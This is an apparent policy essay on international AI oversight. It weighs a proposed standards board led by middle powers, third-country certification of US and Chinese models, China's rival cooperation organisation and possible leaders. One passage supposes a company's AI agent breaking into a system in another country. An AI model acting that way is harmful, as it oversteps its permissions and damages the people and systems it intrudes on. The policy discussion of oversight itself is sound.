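Many analysts doubt that a standards body would have much effect without American and Chinese support, according to reporter.gr. They are right about training and internal use, because the board could ask a developer about both, but only the developer's home state could make it answer.

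The board could still be useful in other ways. Its members could divide up the testing of Chinese open-weight models, agree on one format for incident reports, and peer-review one another's institutes. They could also begin by supervising developers in their own countries, such as Cohere, to show Washington how a home government should supervise its developers.

The board could also draw its first standards from a UN scientific panel, which recommended several layers of protection in September, after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Lianhe Zaobao, these include limits on the tools agents can use, records of what agents do and a way to cut them off when they behave dangerously.

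American companies might take part even if their government did not. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN in September that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested evaluation systems to track AI progress worldwide. Neither was endorsing Canada's board, but its members could ask both companies to join a college and send it their incident reports. Washington could stop the companies from sharing models or technical details, as the export order in June showed.

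American and Chinese officials already sit together on the original Financial Stability Board. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers that many countries have no system for managing the release of advanced models. He wanted safe release "on a global basis" to be a priority, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*. The board is considering what it can do within its mandate. It could agree on what banks should demand from the companies that supply their AI. Such an agreement would not cover hospitals or government websites, but a developer that gave banks information to meet their conditions would find it harder to refuse the same information to other customers.

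The US government does have one reason to want host states to have the right to restrict models. It is a host state for DeepSeek and has already told federal civilian agencies to stop using the company's products. An agreed rule would give such orders more support abroad. But other countries could use the same rule against OpenAI, so the administration may prefer to act alone.

### Whether middle powers can certify for both rivals

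Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, gives middle powers a larger role. Tran argues that even someone with full access to a model's parameters may not be able to tell why it gave a particular answer, and that methods for explaining answers afterwards can contradict one another. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and required disclosures, which give influence to whoever runs them.

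The United States and China also can't credibly verify each other's capabilities or promises. Tran argues that countries with technical skill and ties to both can therefore mediate and certify. Tran calls them "technological swing states" and studies three.

South Korea delays choosing a side because it sells many of its chips to China but depends on the United States for security. After the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in 2022, South Korea obtained exemptions for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories there. Singapore works with each power on different subjects and offers companies a framework for auditing AI that fits several countries' rules. India tries to change what the negotiations are about, and as host of the G20 in 2023 it moved the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

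If this argument is right, a board of middle powers could make it easier for Washington and Beijing to reach an agreement. For example, if both promised to test models for biological weapons risks before release, testers from Singapore could visit an American laboratory and a Chinese one on the same terms. They could then tell each government whether the other had kept its promise, without revealing how either model worked.

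None of Tran's three cases shows the American or Chinese government relying on a middle power's certificate for the other's model. South Korea won exemptions from American rules, but in August 2025 Washington announced that it would end them. Singapore has influenced companies and its neighbours, and India has influenced the wording of summit documents. Tran acknowledges that the paper offers no complete causal theory, and it leaves out the EU and Canada, which would be central to a board.

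A certifier would also need to see unreleased models, which both powers treat as matters of national security. Singapore's close ties to both sides make it look neutral, but they also give each side a reason to fear leaks to the other. The certifier also wouldn't understand how a model works any better than anyone else does. Tran compares AI with medicines, which regulators approve without fully understanding how they work. But a drug regulator can demand trials before a company sells a drug, while Singapore can't make OpenAI or DeepSeek run trials before they train a model or use it internally.

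Washington can examine downloadable Chinese models without a mediator. A middle power might be more useful when an American or Chinese company's AI agent breaks into a system in the other country, because neither government would readily accept the other's account of who was responsible. Experts from a third country could examine the records and say what had happened without seeing the model.

### China's rival organisation

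China already has the kind of organisation that Canada is still discussing. The World AI Cooperation Organisation started with 29 countries, including Pakistan and Russia, according to Business Standard. Indonesia has joined too, and one of its senior economic officials said the country wanted to belong to both the Chinese and American groups and "choose the best system".

China can also offer money. AidData, a research laboratory in Virginia, found Chinese government grants and loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to Business Standard. Kenya is among the largest recipients. Kyle Chan of Brookings says China has to win over other countries to build a coalition, while the United States already has a network of allies.

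This could divide the countries Canada needs. Of those that signed the September statement, Kazakhstan already belongs to the Chinese organisation, Singapore may join it and Kenya receives Chinese money for AI. If a board led by rich countries found China's supervision of a cheap Chinese model inadequate, a Kenyan minister may still not want to restrict the model. Neither Kenya nor Kazakhstan is a member of the Financial Stability Board, so an AI board with the same membership would exclude them. The September statement calls on governments to make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. A board that paid for this access would give Kenya a better reason to join.

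The Chinese organisation has not yet imposed any duties on developers, but its members include a home state, China. Countries that belong to both the organisation and the board could ask Beijing to accept the board's format for incident reports. Washington might object to dual membership, as it has with Pax Silica.

### Who could lead

Canada has the idea, and its prime minister once ran the original board, but its position is weak. It withdrew from trade talks with the United States in August. When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading the international effort, Solomon pointed to planned domestic rules for chatbots and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

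Britain has more to offer because its safety institute has the most experience of testing models before release and the country holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Støre has said he would like Britain to take up the subject during its presidency. But Britain stayed out of the September statement, despite promising, according to Chatham House, to lead work on a global agreement. It may have been wary of harming its relations with Washington. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy told Business Standard that good relations may be vital for Britain's access to chips and data centres.

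The EU has the strongest legal powers, but other governments may suspect that a board led from Brussels would just spread the AI Act. Dividing the work would suit the EU, Britain and Canada better. Britain could organise the testing, Canada could run the board's small staff, and the EU could use its legal powers to get documents that voluntary members can't demand.

The states could start with a college for OpenAI and settle the rest later. Australia, Britain, Canada and the EU have each been asking the company for information or testing its models. If they compared what they received, they would notice when OpenAI told one of them less than another. Much of the EU's material is confidential, but Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share it with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement. Canada could ask for such an agreement now, without waiting for a summit to approve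 its board.
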